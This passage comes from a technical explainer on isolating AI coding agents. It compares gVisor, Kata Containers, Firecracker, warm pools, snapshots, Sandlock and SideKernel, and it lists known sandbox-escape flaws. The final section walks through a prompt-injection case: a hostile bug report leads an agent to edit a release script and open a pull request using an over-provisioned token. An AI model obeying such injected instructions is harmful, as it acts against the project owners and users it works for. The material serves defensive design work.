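About 13% of cases failed on each system, so gVisor can't be the main cause of those failures. Tan and colleagues attribute them to unreliable tests, incomplete build environments and problems in the datasets. One dataset, Multi-SWE-RL, has less than a tenth of the cases but accounts for about 5,100 of the roughly 9,800 failures on ordinary containers, and the engineers say their testing system wasn't yet fully adapted to it. Without that dataset, the failure rate on ordinary containers would be about 7%.

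Some failures that appeared only on gVisor were bugs in gVisor itself. In one, gVisor altered part of a request that Linux leaves unchanged, which made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. In another, the Sentry lacked a system call for copying part of a file. Fixing a few bugs like these repaired hundreds of cases, and gVisor's developers have accepted more than ten such fixes into the main version.

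Other failures came from the tests. An Android project sometimes failed because one part of its build was deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls made this collision more likely, but the build also failed in five of seven runs on an ordinary container.

gVisor's final score is slightly higher than the ordinary containers' score, by about 100 cases, but this doesn't mean that it runs software better. A test that fails at random can tip either way. The average also hides differences within the datasets: two Terminal-Bench cases still failed on gVisor after passing on ordinary containers, and gVisor remained about 65 cases behind on Multi-SWE-RL.

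Tencent's engineers published these figures on gVisor's own blog after the company had already chosen gVisor, and they measured the final score on the same cases that had guided their fixes. Software outside the ten datasets could have incompatibilities that nobody has found yet, so the score before the fixes may better predict how well such software will run. That score was only 1.6 percentage points below that of ordinary containers, and compatibility has improved since. In September 2026, gVisor's developers announced support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

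### How much slower is it?

gVisor adds almost nothing to the cost of pure calculation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes the slowdown mainly to system calls, which have to pass through extra layers, and to parts of the Sentry that are less optimised than Linux. Better code can reduce the second cost, but some of the first will always remain.

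Calling getpid repeatedly is a good way to measure interception, because finding the number takes almost no time. Engineers at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, published these results in a 2021 post on the gVisor blog:

| System | Time for one getpid call |
|---|---|
| Linux | 62 nanoseconds |
| Linux with a defence against processor side channels | 236 nanoseconds |
| gVisor with KVM | 830 nanoseconds |
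| gVisor with ptrace, the method that Systrap replaced | 6,249 nanoseconds |

With KVM, a call took about 13 times as long as on plain Linux, or 3.5 times as long as on Linux with the defence. With ptrace it took about 100 times as long as on plain Linux. Yet in the same post, Ant reported that 70% of its applications lost less than 1% of their speed on gVisor, and another 25% lost less than 3%.

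These results are compatible because most programs spend little of their time making system calls. KVM adds 768 nanoseconds to each getpid call. At that rate, a program that makes 10,000 calls a second loses about 0.8% of its time, while one that makes 200,000 loses about 15%. The overhead is larger for many of the calls that real programs make, particularly those that involve files. Ant had also tuned gVisor for its own applications, so another company might not do as well.

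Comparisons from outside the gVisor community are less favourable. Edera, which sells a competing sandbox, cites a 2019 USENIX study that found system calls 2 to 11 times slower on gVisor, but acknowledges that Systrap has since improved their speed. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), an evaluation of Edera's product, found gVisor slower than Edera on every system call tested. Compiling the Linux kernel took 5% longer on Edera than on Docker, and Edera was 59% faster than gVisor. gVisor therefore took about 1.7 or 2.6 times as long as Docker, depending on whether "59% faster" means 59% more speed or 59% less time.

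Memory can be a bottleneck when many tasks share a machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured a program's performance as up to seven memory-intensive programs were added alongside it. gVisor was slower than ordinary containers from the start because it translates memory addresses twice. It slowed further as programs were added because all the sandboxes were competing for a lock in the host kernel that lets only one program at a time use part of the memory system. Separate Sentries don't remove this competition, since each still gets its memory from the host.

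Published gVisor benchmarks warrant some caution. The charts in the Performance Guide mostly measure ptrace, and a gVisor developer said in August 2026 that they were about six years old and needed updating. He was replying to *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), which reported that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container at disk access. The developer thought something must be wrong with that test.

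gVisor slows work like Task A the most, since installing packages and building software involve many small file operations. A team could time its own installation and tests on both systems before choosing. Task B mostly waits for the model and the network, so its user would probably not notice the difference.

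## How do Kata Containers and Firecracker isolate a task?

Kata Containers and Firecracker protect the host by running a task's code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. Unlike gVisor, a virtual machine can run ordinary Linux, because the processor helps keep the guest kernel separate from the host's.

Kata Containers is a container runtime, which sets up containers for a container manager such as containerd. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the host program that creates a virtual machine and emulates its disk, network card and other devices. Kata needs a virtual machine monitor and can use Firecracker, but a platform can also use Firecracker without Kata.

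### How the processor separates two kernels

A processor normally has a privileged mode for the kernel and an unprivileged mode for everything else. Hardware virtualization adds a guest mode that contains both. The guest kernel controls the programs in its own virtual machine but cannot control the host. The host keeps a table that maps the guest's memory onto the machine's real memory, and the guest cannot address any memory the table doesn't map.

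When the guest needs something from outside, such as data from a disk, the processor leaves guest mode and hands control to the host, which is called a VM exit. On Linux, control passes to KVM in the host kernel. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* (Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues) explains that KVM handles most exits itself but leaves input and output to the monitor.

When a program in a virtual machine calls getpid, the guest kernel handles the call without involving the host. When a test in task A opens a settings file, the guest kernel first checks its own page cache. If the file isn't there, the guest kernel uses a standard called virtio to request the data from its virtual disk, placing the request in memory that the monitor can read. The monitor fetches the data from a disk image on the host and copies it into the guest's memory. The host kernel therefore receives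 the monitor's read, not the test's original call.

AWS engineers report in *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls, which limits how strict a container's filter can be. A guest kernel, by contrast, can offer all of Linux's features because the design treats it as untrusted. An attacker who used Copy Fail inside a virtual machine would normally become root only there, and would need another flaw to reach the host.

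### A Kata launch, step by step

For an ordinary container, containerd usually calls a runtime named runc, which sets up the namespaces and filters and starts the program on the host kernel. If an operator has chosen Kata, containerd calls Kata's runtime instead. Kata Containers' *Guest assets* and the project's architecture document describe what happens next:

1. The runtime reads its configuration file and starts a virtual machine monitor.
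2. The monitor creates a virtual machine and boots the guest kernel, along with a small system image that contains little beyond what it needs to start containers.
3. The guest system starts the Kata agent, a supervising program that has nothing to do with AI.
4. The runtime asks the Kata agent to create a container.
5. The Kata agent sets up namespaces and control groups inside the virtual machine and starts the task's program there.

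The program therefore runs in a container inside a virtual machine. Its files come from the container image that the user or platform chose, which can contain a different Linux distribution from the virtual machine's own small system image. The container separates the program from the Kata agent and lets the agent monitor the program's resource use.

When the program exits, the Kata agent reports the result to the runtime, which shuts down the monitor and with it the virtual machine. Any background process the task left running then ends too. Changes to a folder that the host shared with the virtual machine remain.

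### How commands and files cross the boundary

The runtime and the Kata agent communicate over vsock, a direct connection between a virtual machine and its host that doesn't use the network. It carries commands such as "create a container" and the program's input and output. A platform can therefore still control a sandbox after cutting off its network access. Administrators can also set a policy that turns off some of the agent's commands.

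This channel needs careful design because a task that takes over the guest can send any data through it to the host. Agache and colleagues make the same point about the equivalent channel in AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. That channel connects one customer's code to a program that manages many customers' virtual machines.

Files can pass between the host and the virtual machine in two ways. The first is a shared folder, which the guest mounts using virtio-fs. Kata Containers' *Storage* explains that the runtime starts a separate file-serving process on the host for each virtual machine. In task A, this process could give the agent access to a copy of the repository, and the platform could read the edited files without copying them out.

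The second way is to give the guest a virtual disk. The guest kernel then keeps track of files and folders, and the host only reads and writes numbered blocks of data. Kata Containers recommends this where possible, to avoid sharing a filesystem between a trusted host and an untrusted container. Agache and colleagues similarly chose virtual disks for Firecracker because the host's filesystem code is large and complex, and a virtual disk keeps the guest away from much of it.

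### One pod for each task

According to Kata Containers' *Kubernetes support*, Kata turns each Kubernetes pod into one virtual machine. When Kubernetes adds a second container to a pod, Kata starts it in the existing virtual machine, so only namespaces and the other ordinary container restrictions separate the two containers.

Each task therefore needs its own pod, as with gVisor. If tasks A and B shared one, a hostile package in task A could use a flaw like Copy Fail to take over task B, even though the host would remain safe.

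Helper containers raise the same problem. Developers often put a supporting program, such as a network proxy, in the same pod as the main one. If the proxy holds a credential, a task that takes over the guest kernel can read the credential.

### Choosing a virtual machine monitor

Kata Containers supports four monitors, all of which use KVM. QEMU is the oldest and has the most features. Kata's developers built Dragonball into their newer runtime as the default. The memory figures below come from tests by Agache and colleagues, who did not test Dragonball.

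| Monitor | Language | Shared folders in Kata | Direct use of host devices, such as GPUs, in Kata | Monitor's memory per virtual machine (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | C | Yes | Yes | about 131 MB |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | Yes | Yes | about 13 MB |
| Dragonball | Rust | Yes | Yes | not tested |
| Firecracker | Rust | No | No | about 3 MB |

Firecracker's missing features affect how a team sets up its machines. The *Firecracker Sandbox* guide from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, warns that containerd's default way of storing container images won't work with Firecracker. The team has to install block-based storage first, or the pods will fail to start.

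All four monitors need a machine where KVM works. On most rented servers, the provider has to allow nested virtualization for this, in which one virtual machine runs inside another.

### Firecracker's small set of devices

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda. Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and used ordinary containers inside it to separate that customer's programs. The engineers disliked having to trade off security against compatibility, and they found it hard to pack work efficiently into virtual machines of fixed sizes. They switched Lambda to Firecracker in 2018, running one Firecracker process for each microVM.

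The 2020 Firecracker paper lists few emulated devices: network cards, disks, a serial port for text output, and part of a keyboard controller, which takes fewer than 50 lines of code. QEMU emulates more than 40 devices, including sound and video hardware that a coding task is unlikely to need. At the time, QEMU had over 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker had about 50,000. Firecracker is written in Rust, which guards against memory errors much as Go does.

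A flaw in one of these devices might still let a guest take over the Firecracker process. A companion program called the jailer limits what the attacker could do next. Before the guest starts, the jailer gives Firecracker its own process and network namespaces, removes most of its privileges and confines it to a folder that holds only the files it needs. A seccomp filter then restricts its system calls. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls. One of these sends commands to devices, and the filter allowed 30 such commands, 22 of which KVM needed.

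The number of system calls a filter allows is only a rough guide to how exposed the host kernel is, because a single KVM command can set off a great deal of work in the kernel. The Sentry's filter allows 84 calls, but that doesn't mean the host kernel is three times as exposed to gVisor.

Since the paper, Firecracker has gained features such as persistent memory devices and the ability to add memory to a running guest, according to LinuxLinks, which also lists a separate system-call filter for each of Firecracker's threads. Each extra device gives a hostile guest more code to attack.

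A platform that uses Firecracker also has to set how long each sandbox lasts. Lambda reuses a microVM for successive requests to the same program for up to 12 hours, and in an example in the paper, a counter keeps its value from one request to the next. To give each task its own sandbox, a platform has to destroy the microVM when the task ends.

### Start-up time and memory

In 2020, AWS's engineers reported that Firecracker could start application code in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead, and that one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second. Firecracker's specification similarly limits memory overhead to 5 MiB and the time from the start command to the guest's first program to 125 milliseconds. These limits apply to a microVM with two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker.

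The overhead counts only the monitor's own memory, not the guest's. At the measured 3 MB each, a thousand Firecracker processes would use about 3 GB, compared with about 131 GB for a thousand QEMU processes. But if every guest used its full 256 MiB, the guests would need another 250 GiB under either monitor. Platforms can promise more memory than they have because few guests use their full share at once. In production, AWS promised Lambda guests up to ten times the processor time and memory that the machine had.

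The start-up time depends heavily on the guest kernel. In the same paper, the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than the tuned one, partly because it waited for devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A network card added about 20 milliseconds. With Kata, the Kata agent must also start and create a container. Agent Sandbox gives roughly 125 milliseconds for Kata with Firecracker, but that looks like Firecracker's own figure, so task A will probably wait longer before it can run its first command.

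In 2020, a Firecracker guest could do only about 13,000 small disk reads a second on a test machine whose disks could handle over 340,000, because Firecracker processed requests one at a time. The engineers expected to fix this, so the figure may not apply to current versions. Disk performance is still worth testing for task A, which installs packages made up of many small files.

### What a virtual machine leaves exposed

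The monitor's device code is one target, because it processes requests from a hostile guest. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a root user in a guest crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. It was an out-of-bounds write, the kind of memory error that Rust normally prevents. The flaw was in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. Firecracker did not have this support in 2020, and operators still have to turn it on. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS said none of its services were affected.

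The jailer has also had a flaw that let a user overwrite files on the host in certain circumstances, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). This flaw did not affect AWS's services because AWS had already restricted access to the host and to the jailer's folder. Other operators could protect themselves by installing the update or restricting the folder in the same way.

A flaw in KVM is more serious because KVM is part of the host kernel. An attacker who exploited it directly could bypass both Firecracker and the jailer. The training website iximiuz Labs turned off nested virtualization after a series of serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel, so its lesson *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is currently unavailable.

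Attackers can also reach the host through shared folders. In May 2026, CraftedSignal reported a flaw in Kata's file sharing that let an attacker with root in the guest run code as root on the host. gVisor's most serious flaw of 2026 was in the Gofer, which does a similar job. The Kata flaw and Firecracker's PCI flaw both required root in the guest, so the guest kernel is still worth patching even if nobody else uses it.

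Processor side channels can leak secrets between virtual machines even if no code escapes its virtual machine. Agache and colleagues say that no single layer can stop all of these attacks. They recommend, among other measures, turning off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core and not sharing files between virtual machines. Both measures have drawbacks, and AWS uses them for Lambda but accepts that others may not. Weissman and colleagues note that KVM's defences against Spectre come from Linux, so installing Firecracker on an old or badly configured host doesn't provide them.

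Finally, whoever configures the virtual machine may be able to weaken its isolation. GCVE's *Kata Containers have VM Escape via virtiofsd Argument Injection* (2026) records a flaw, CVE-2026-44210, in versions of Kata before 3.31.0. By default, these versions let anyone with permission to create a pod change a setting for the shared-folder service. The change could expose all of the host's files to the virtual machine, even though the hardware boundary worked as designed.

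Code already running in a sandbox could exploit this flaw only if it could also create pods. The danger was greatest for platforms that accepted pod definitions from customers or gave an agent a Kubernetes token to start its own sandboxes. The severity score submitted through GitHub was 5.8 out of 10 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 9.9 (critical). The two scores aren't directly comparable because they used different versions of the scoring system. For a platform that lets strangers define pods, the higher rating seems more accurate.

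### Are virtual machines safer than gVisor?

Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* recommends Kata to users who want the "strongest security boundary", and gVisor to those who want isolation without special hardware. Superuser, published by the foundation that hosts Kata, argues that ordinary containers suit software whose behaviour is known in advance, but that agents need hardware virtualization because their behaviour is unpredictable.

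The technical argument for microVMs is that they expose a smaller interface to hostile code. gVisor's Sentry has to imitate most of Linux's system calls for that code. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles them, and the guest reaches the host only through KVM and a few simple devices. Agache and colleagues add that a virtual machine monitor mostly uses well-tested parts of the host kernel. They cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code.

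There are also good arguments for gVisor. Its developers point out that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, also exposes an interface that an attacker can exploit. KVM had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, and a single flaw in it can be enough to let an attacker reach the host. With Systrap, a task's code doesn't use KVM, and an attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to get past its filter. The argument about well-tested code may also apply to the Sentry, since it too makes a limited set of host calls.

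How gVisor's security compares with that of a virtual machine depends largely on the virtual machine monitor. Firecracker and KVM together had about 170,000 lines of code in 2020, while QEMU and KVM had over 1.5 million. QEMU could also need up to 270 system calls, so it is much harder to confine than Firecracker or gVisor's Sentry. A carefully configured gVisor sandbox could well be safer than Kata with QEMU and a shared folder.

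Counts of published flaws don't show whether gVisor or a microVM is safer, because they also depend on how many people were looking and what each project chooses to report. Virtual machines aren't inherently safer. A microVM with few devices, no shared folders and an up-to-date host is probably harder to escape than gVisor, because hostile code has less to attack. For most teams, though, choosing between the two probably matters less than moving from an ordinary container to either one. containerd's threat model treats the host kernel as the main security boundary for containers and advises using gVisor or Kata for untrusted code.

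| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel boundary | Code calls the host kernel directly, through a filter | The Sentry answers the code's calls and makes a limited set of its own to the host | A guest kernel answers the code's calls, with KVM and a monitor between it and the host |
| Hardware needs | Any Linux server | Any supported Linux server, with Systrap | KVM, on a physical machine or through nested virtualization |
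| Compatibility | Most Linux software, except programs that need blocked calls | Most Linux software, with occasional differences in behaviour | Ordinary Linux, but some monitors lack GPUs or shared folders |
| Overhead | Lowest | Slower system calls and file access, with little effect on calculation | Time to boot and memory for each guest kernel, and some cost for disk and network access |
| Main remaining risk | One flaw in the host kernel | Flaws in both the Sentry and the host kernel, or one in the Gofer | A flaw in KVM, the monitor or a shared-folder service |

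## What does it take to create and destroy a sandbox for every task?

A platform that isolates every task has to prepare sandboxes as fast as tasks arrive and delete them when the tasks end. On Kubernetes, the Agent Sandbox project automates much of this. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the project as an orchestrator that creates, pauses and deletes pods but leaves isolation to gVisor, Kata Containers or another runtime.

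### The life of one sandbox

Agent Sandbox adds four kinds of object to Kubernetes:

- A Sandbox is a single pod with a fixed network name and, optionally, storage that survives restarts.
- A SandboxTemplate is a reusable description of a sandbox, including its container image and its runtime.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps sandboxes made from a template running before anyone needs them.
- A SandboxClaim is a request for a sandbox from a pool.

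According to Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*, administrators own the templates and users make the claims. An administrator can therefore choose gVisor or Kata once, by setting one field in the template. Users who can only make claims shouldn't be able to switch to a weaker runtime.

Task A, in which an agent fixes a failing test, might go through these steps:

1. The platform creates a claim that names a warm pool.
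2. Agent Sandbox assigns a waiting sandbox to the claim and starts preparing a replacement.
3. The platform copies the repository into the sandbox. Crabbox's *Agent Sandbox Provider* describes one way to do this, which is to pack the developer's local copy into an archive and unpack it in the pod.
4. The agent installs packages, edits the code and runs the tests.
5. If the agent has to wait a long time, perhaps for the developer to answer a question, the platform can save the sandbox's state and stop it.
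6. The platform copies out the agent's changes.
7. The platform deletes the claim, and Agent Sandbox deletes the sandbox.

Agent Sandbox can also delete a sandbox at a preset time, in case the platform crashes before the last step. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presents this as a precaution against unpredictable agents.

Agent Sandbox does not limit a sandbox to one task. Kubernetes' *Documentation* promotes persistent storage as a way for agents to reuse files and installed packages across sessions. An operator who wants a separate sandbox for each task has to create a new claim each time and ensure that no storage outlasts the claim.

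### What a start costs

Firecracker's specification allows 125 milliseconds to start a microVM. That is about 0.02% of a ten-minute task, but 2.5 times as long as a 50-millisecond code call. Other sandboxes start more slowly. Kubernetes (2026) puts the overhead of a new pod at about a second, and tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, uses 30 seconds as its example of a slow start.

| Start-up time | Share of a ten-minute task | Compared with a 50-millisecond call | Total for 40 calls, each in a new sandbox |
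|---|---|---|---|
| 125 milliseconds | 0.02% | 2.5 times as long | 5 seconds |
| 1 second | 0.17% | 20 times as long | 40 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 5% | 600 times as long | 20 minutes |

Creating a sandbox for every task adds little overhead unless the sandbox starts very slowly. Creating one for every call is probably still practical if it starts in 125 milliseconds, at least when nobody is watching the screen, but not if it takes 30 seconds.

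Memory overhead is also small, at 3 to 5 GB for every 1,000 microVMs, and few services need that many at once. In an example from tianpan.co, a service handles 10,000 tasks a day. If each task takes ten minutes, an average of about 69 run at the same time, and their overhead would be at most 350 MB, far less than the guests themselves would use.

Booting the virtual machine may be the shortest part of the wait for a sandbox. Microsoft's *Performance* reports that its own virtual-machine sandbox started on a Mac in 0.37 seconds with Alpine, a very small version of Linux, 0.88 seconds with Ubuntu, and 0.91 seconds with an image prepared for agents. Without hardware virtualization, the same software runs 10 to 50 times slower. Another agent sandbox takes about 0.58 seconds to boot, and Capsem's *Performance Results* identifies setting up network rules and creating a Python environment as the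 slowest stages.

A machine that doesn't already have the container image must download it first. A 2 GB image takes at least 16 seconds over a 1 Gbps connection. Task A then has to install the project's packages. If that takes a minute, it is 480 times as long as starting the microVM, so a team would save far more time by putting common packages in the image than by finding a faster virtual machine monitor.

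### Warm pools

With a warm pool, this wait happens before the task arrives. Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that Google's managed version can assign 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together), and that 90% of assignments take at most 200 milliseconds.

A pool of sandboxes prepared in advance uses memory while the sandboxes wait for tasks. Suppose an average of one task per second arrives at a busy time and a replacement sandbox takes 30 seconds to prepare. The pool must cover about 30 arrivals before the first replacement is ready. If tasks arrive at random, more than 30 will come in almost half of all 30-second periods, so a pool of 45 would be safer. At 256 MiB per sandbox, that pool could use about 11 GiB.

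ms-enclave, a library for running code in sandboxes, suggests a different calculation: multiply the requests per second by the average number of seconds each one runs. With ten-minute tasks, that gives a pool of 600. The formula suits a pool that takes sandboxes back after use, as ms-enclave's example does, but reusing a sandbox can pass one task's leftovers to another. If the platform destroys each sandbox, the 600 in use still need memory, but the pool of idle ones only has to cover the time it takes to prepare replacements.

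Very large services can also empty a pool faster than Kubernetes can refill it. Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* says one pool can sustain at most about 70 to 85 new sandboxes a second. If claims arrived at 300 a second, a pool of 1,000 would run out in less than five seconds. The guide recommends splitting large pools and limiting how quickly each one refills, because a burst of refill requests can overload Kubernetes and leave the pool empty. A service with 10,000 tasks a day receives one every nine seconds on average and wouldn't normally have this problem.

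Google also offers a reserve of suspended virtual machines that can refill the warm pool, as a compromise between keeping sandboxes running and starting them from nothing. Suspended machines cost a fraction of what running ones do.

### Snapshots and copies

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's files and sometimes its memory. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* describes a system that captures a pod's running state and uploads it to a storage bucket. The system works with gVisor but not with microVMs. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes an equivalent for microVMs, a Lambda service that starts each one from a Firecracker snapshot taken after the application inside has finished loading.

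A platform can restore a snapshot to continue the same task, or use it to start many new sandboxes. Kubernetes' *Snapshots* recommends grouping snapshots by sandbox, so that each sandbox resumes only from its own. Grouping them by template instead lets every sandbox in a warm pool start from one "golden" snapshot, with packages installed and programs already running. Google says restoring snapshots this way cuts start-up from minutes to seconds, according to Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes*.

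Copying a running machine also copies things that ought to exist only once, most obviously secrets. If a program has loaded a token, the token is in the saved memory, and every sandbox that starts from the snapshot receives it. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposes a partial solution in which programs mark sensitive memory and the system wipes it when the machine suspends. Access to the stored snapshots matters too. In Google Cloud's example, the sandbox runs under an account that can read, create and delete objects throughout the snapshot bucket. Unless the operator prevents code in the sandbox from using this account, one task may be able to read another's saved memory.

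Random numbers are a less obvious problem. Software usually calculates them from a secret starting value, so two copies of a sandbox with the same starting value produce the same sequence. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, warns that this can make cryptographic keys predictable. Two sandboxes might also give different files the same supposedly unique name. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit identifier that changes whenever a virtual machine is cloned or restored to an earlier state, so that the software inside can detect the change and get fresh randomness. Linux uses this identifier for its own random-number generator, but FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, a conference talk, warns that many ordinary programs have no proper way to respond.

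Copies may also start with the same network address, or with connections that the other side has already closed. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* says that restoring a snapshot closes active external connections, so programs have to reconnect.

Disks that aren't part of the snapshot are a risk. Google's snapshots include the container's own files but exclude separately attached persistent volumes. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Pod snapshots* describes how a program can keep writing to such a volume after the snapshot, so that a later restore combines old memory with newer files. A database might then damage its own records. Two restored copies that write to the same disk could do similar damage or pass hostile files to each other.

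### Preparing a sandbox for a stranger's code

A shared snapshot is safest if the platform takes it before any secret enters the sandbox or any task runs there. The platform can add the repository and the task's credentials after assigning the sandbox.

Each copy needs its own network address, sandbox identifier, cryptographic keys and source of randomness. The platform also has to erase anything private that the setup process left behind, such as login files, tokens in environment variables and the shell's command history. Before assigning the sandbox, it should verify that:

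- no earlier task has used the sandbox;
- no other sandbox can write to its disks;
- the intended runtime and network rules are in force;
- the image and any guest kernel have current security updates.

The last check matters because a warm sandbox may be out of date. A Kata sandbox started before the Copy Fail fix would still have the vulnerable guest kernel, even if its template now specifies a patched one.

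Some of these checks are easy to automate. Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation* gives a command that lists the runtime each pod is set to use. A platform can test erasure by writing a marker file in one sandbox, destroying that sandbox and searching for the file in the next.

Destroying a sandbox should delete the task's snapshots and volumes as well as end its running processes. Google Cloud advises turning off soft delete, which keeps deleted files for a set period, because it adds charges for temporary snapshot files. Turning it off also prevents secrets in deleted snapshots from staying in storage. Even complete deletion doesn't revoke a token that an attacker has already copied out of the sandbox.

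### Agent Substrate and idle agents

Agents often sit idle while they wait for a person or an event. Royal and Hockin explain that Kubernetes works well for thousands of long-running services but struggles with millions of agents that keep stopping and starting. Google therefore began a second project, Agent Substrate, which moves agents on and off machines without having Kubernetes create a pod each time.

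Agent Substrate calls each application an actor and each ready pod a worker. When an actor becomes idle, the system saves its memory and files and gives the worker to another actor. The first actor can later resume on any free worker, usually in less than a second. In the project's demonstration, about 250 actors shared eight pods. If each pod runs one actor at a time, each actor can be active for only about 3% of the time on average, or 19 seconds in every ten minutes. That might suit agents that are waiting for approval, but task A would probably spend longer running tests.

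Agent Substrate doesn't automatically isolate each task. kagent's *Code Share* defines an actor as one agent session, so a developer would have to create a new actor for every task. A worker serves different actors in turn, so complete clean-up between actors is essential. Agent Substrate supports gVisor and microVMs, but its developers say it isn't ready for production use.

### Sandlock for very short steps

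Sandlock is designed to isolate individual commands on a developer's Linux computer with little overhead. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out that one task may run dozens of commands a minute and that developers often can't use administrator privileges freely. Sandlock needs neither those privileges nor a container image.

Sandlock divides its rules into two kinds. It loads fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, into the kernel before the command starts. It applies most of these through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files and some network ports, and adds a seccomp filter. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox for a decision. The supervisor refuses any request it can't check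 safely.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory. That would add 10% to a 50-millisecond call, while a microVM that takes 125 milliseconds to start would add 250%. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes per second to Redis, a database | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
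| Reads per second from Redis | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Small network exchange, with Sandlock's supervisor checking each message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 19 microseconds |

The differences between the Redis test results with Sandlock and those without a sandbox are within normal variation. The supervisor's 35 microseconds would matter to a program that exchanges many small messages, but not to one that waits for a language model.

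Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, make and pytest unmodified in Sandlock after giving each tool access to its temporary folders. Ten checks of Sandlock's restrictions also gave the expected results. These are small tests by Sandlock's own developers, and a wider compatibility study is still to come. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later.

Sandlock's main weakness is that the code still uses the host kernel, so a kernel flaw like Copy Fail could let a command escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what Sandlock protects against, and recommend microVMs where different customers may be hostile to each other. A cautious team could run the whole task in a microVM with a recent kernel and use Sandlock inside it to separate individual steps.

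### SideKernel on a Mac

Developers who use Macs can't run Sandlock directly because it depends on Linux. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox that starts a new microVM each time the developer opens it. Apple's virtualization software runs the microVM, which uses a Linux kernel from Kata Containers and files from Ubuntu. The microVM can read and change the developer's current folder. A proxy on the Mac adds the agent's login credentials to its requests, so the credentials normally stay outside the microVM.

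Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests, each checking whether the product had a built-in way to do something. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12.

| Area | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing files with the Mac | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Networking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Setting up the environment | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

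One of SideKernel's failures was that it couldn't allow chosen network destinations while blocking the rest. The score measures convenience more than security or broad software compatibility, and Prasakis designed the tests while developing SideKernel. He tested it only on M1 and M4 Macs, reports no start-up times, and says nobody has formally reviewed its security. Because the guest runs Linux, an agent can't use SideKernel to test native Mac applications.

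Prasakis also surveyed 68 people who use coding agents, and only 26 currently used a sandbox. Among 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained of having to set everything up from scratch and four of slowness. This was an informal survey of a small, technical group, but it suggests that repeated setup discourages people more than start-up time does.

### Does a fresh sandbox waste useful work?

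Starting each task in a new sandbox can mean reinstalling packages, rebuilding software and losing files that took hours to produce. Teams usually avoid this by storing reusable packages, builds and files outside the sandbox and loading them into each new one. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, lets a team prepare a "golden workspace", a file snapshot that is copied into each new sandbox, so changes made by one task don't affect the others.

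SideKernel has a more personal version of this idea, a `save` command that keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes. The command runs inside the microVM, though, and Prasakis describes an approval prompt for importing extra files but not for saving. If a hostile agent could run `save`, its changes might reach every later task. It would be safer to let only the developer or a trusted setup job change the shared starting point.

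The platform also has to get the results out of the sandbox. For task A, the natural result is a patch, a text file that lists the lines the agent added and removed. To produce it, the platform can copy out the edited files, compare them with the original repository and discard everything else. It should use its own clean copy of Git's settings for the comparison, because settings altered in the sandbox can make Git run commands on the host.

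A patch can still contain harmful code, so someone has to review it before it runs anywhere important. Changes to build scripts or to instruction files such as AGENTS.md deserve extra attention because agents may run those scripts or follow those instructions in later tasks. Sandlock supports this review by holding back a command's file changes until the developer's software accepts or discards them. SideKernel lets the agent edit the real folder directly. This saves a step, but the agent can damage or delete anything in the folder before the developer reviews its changes.

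## What can an isolated agent still do?

An agent that cannot escape its sandbox can still use everything inside it. Suppose task B, the summary of public bug reports, runs in a microVM that no code can break out of. The platform gives every sandbox the same settings, though, so this one has a shell and the repository token that only task A needs. A hostile bug report could then cause harm in four steps:

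1. The agent downloads the bug reports, as it should. One of them tells the agent to change the project's release script and open a pull request.
2. The model mistakes this for part of its job and requests the necessary commands.
3. A program in the sandbox sends the pull request, with the token, to the site that hosts the project.
4. The site finds that the token is valid and opens the pull request.

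Isolation doesn't stop this attack because it never touches the host or another sandbox, a limit that gVisor's developers acknowledge. A list of approved websites wouldn't stop it either, because the attack uses the same site the agent needs to read the reports. The pull request also stays open after the platform destroys the microVM.

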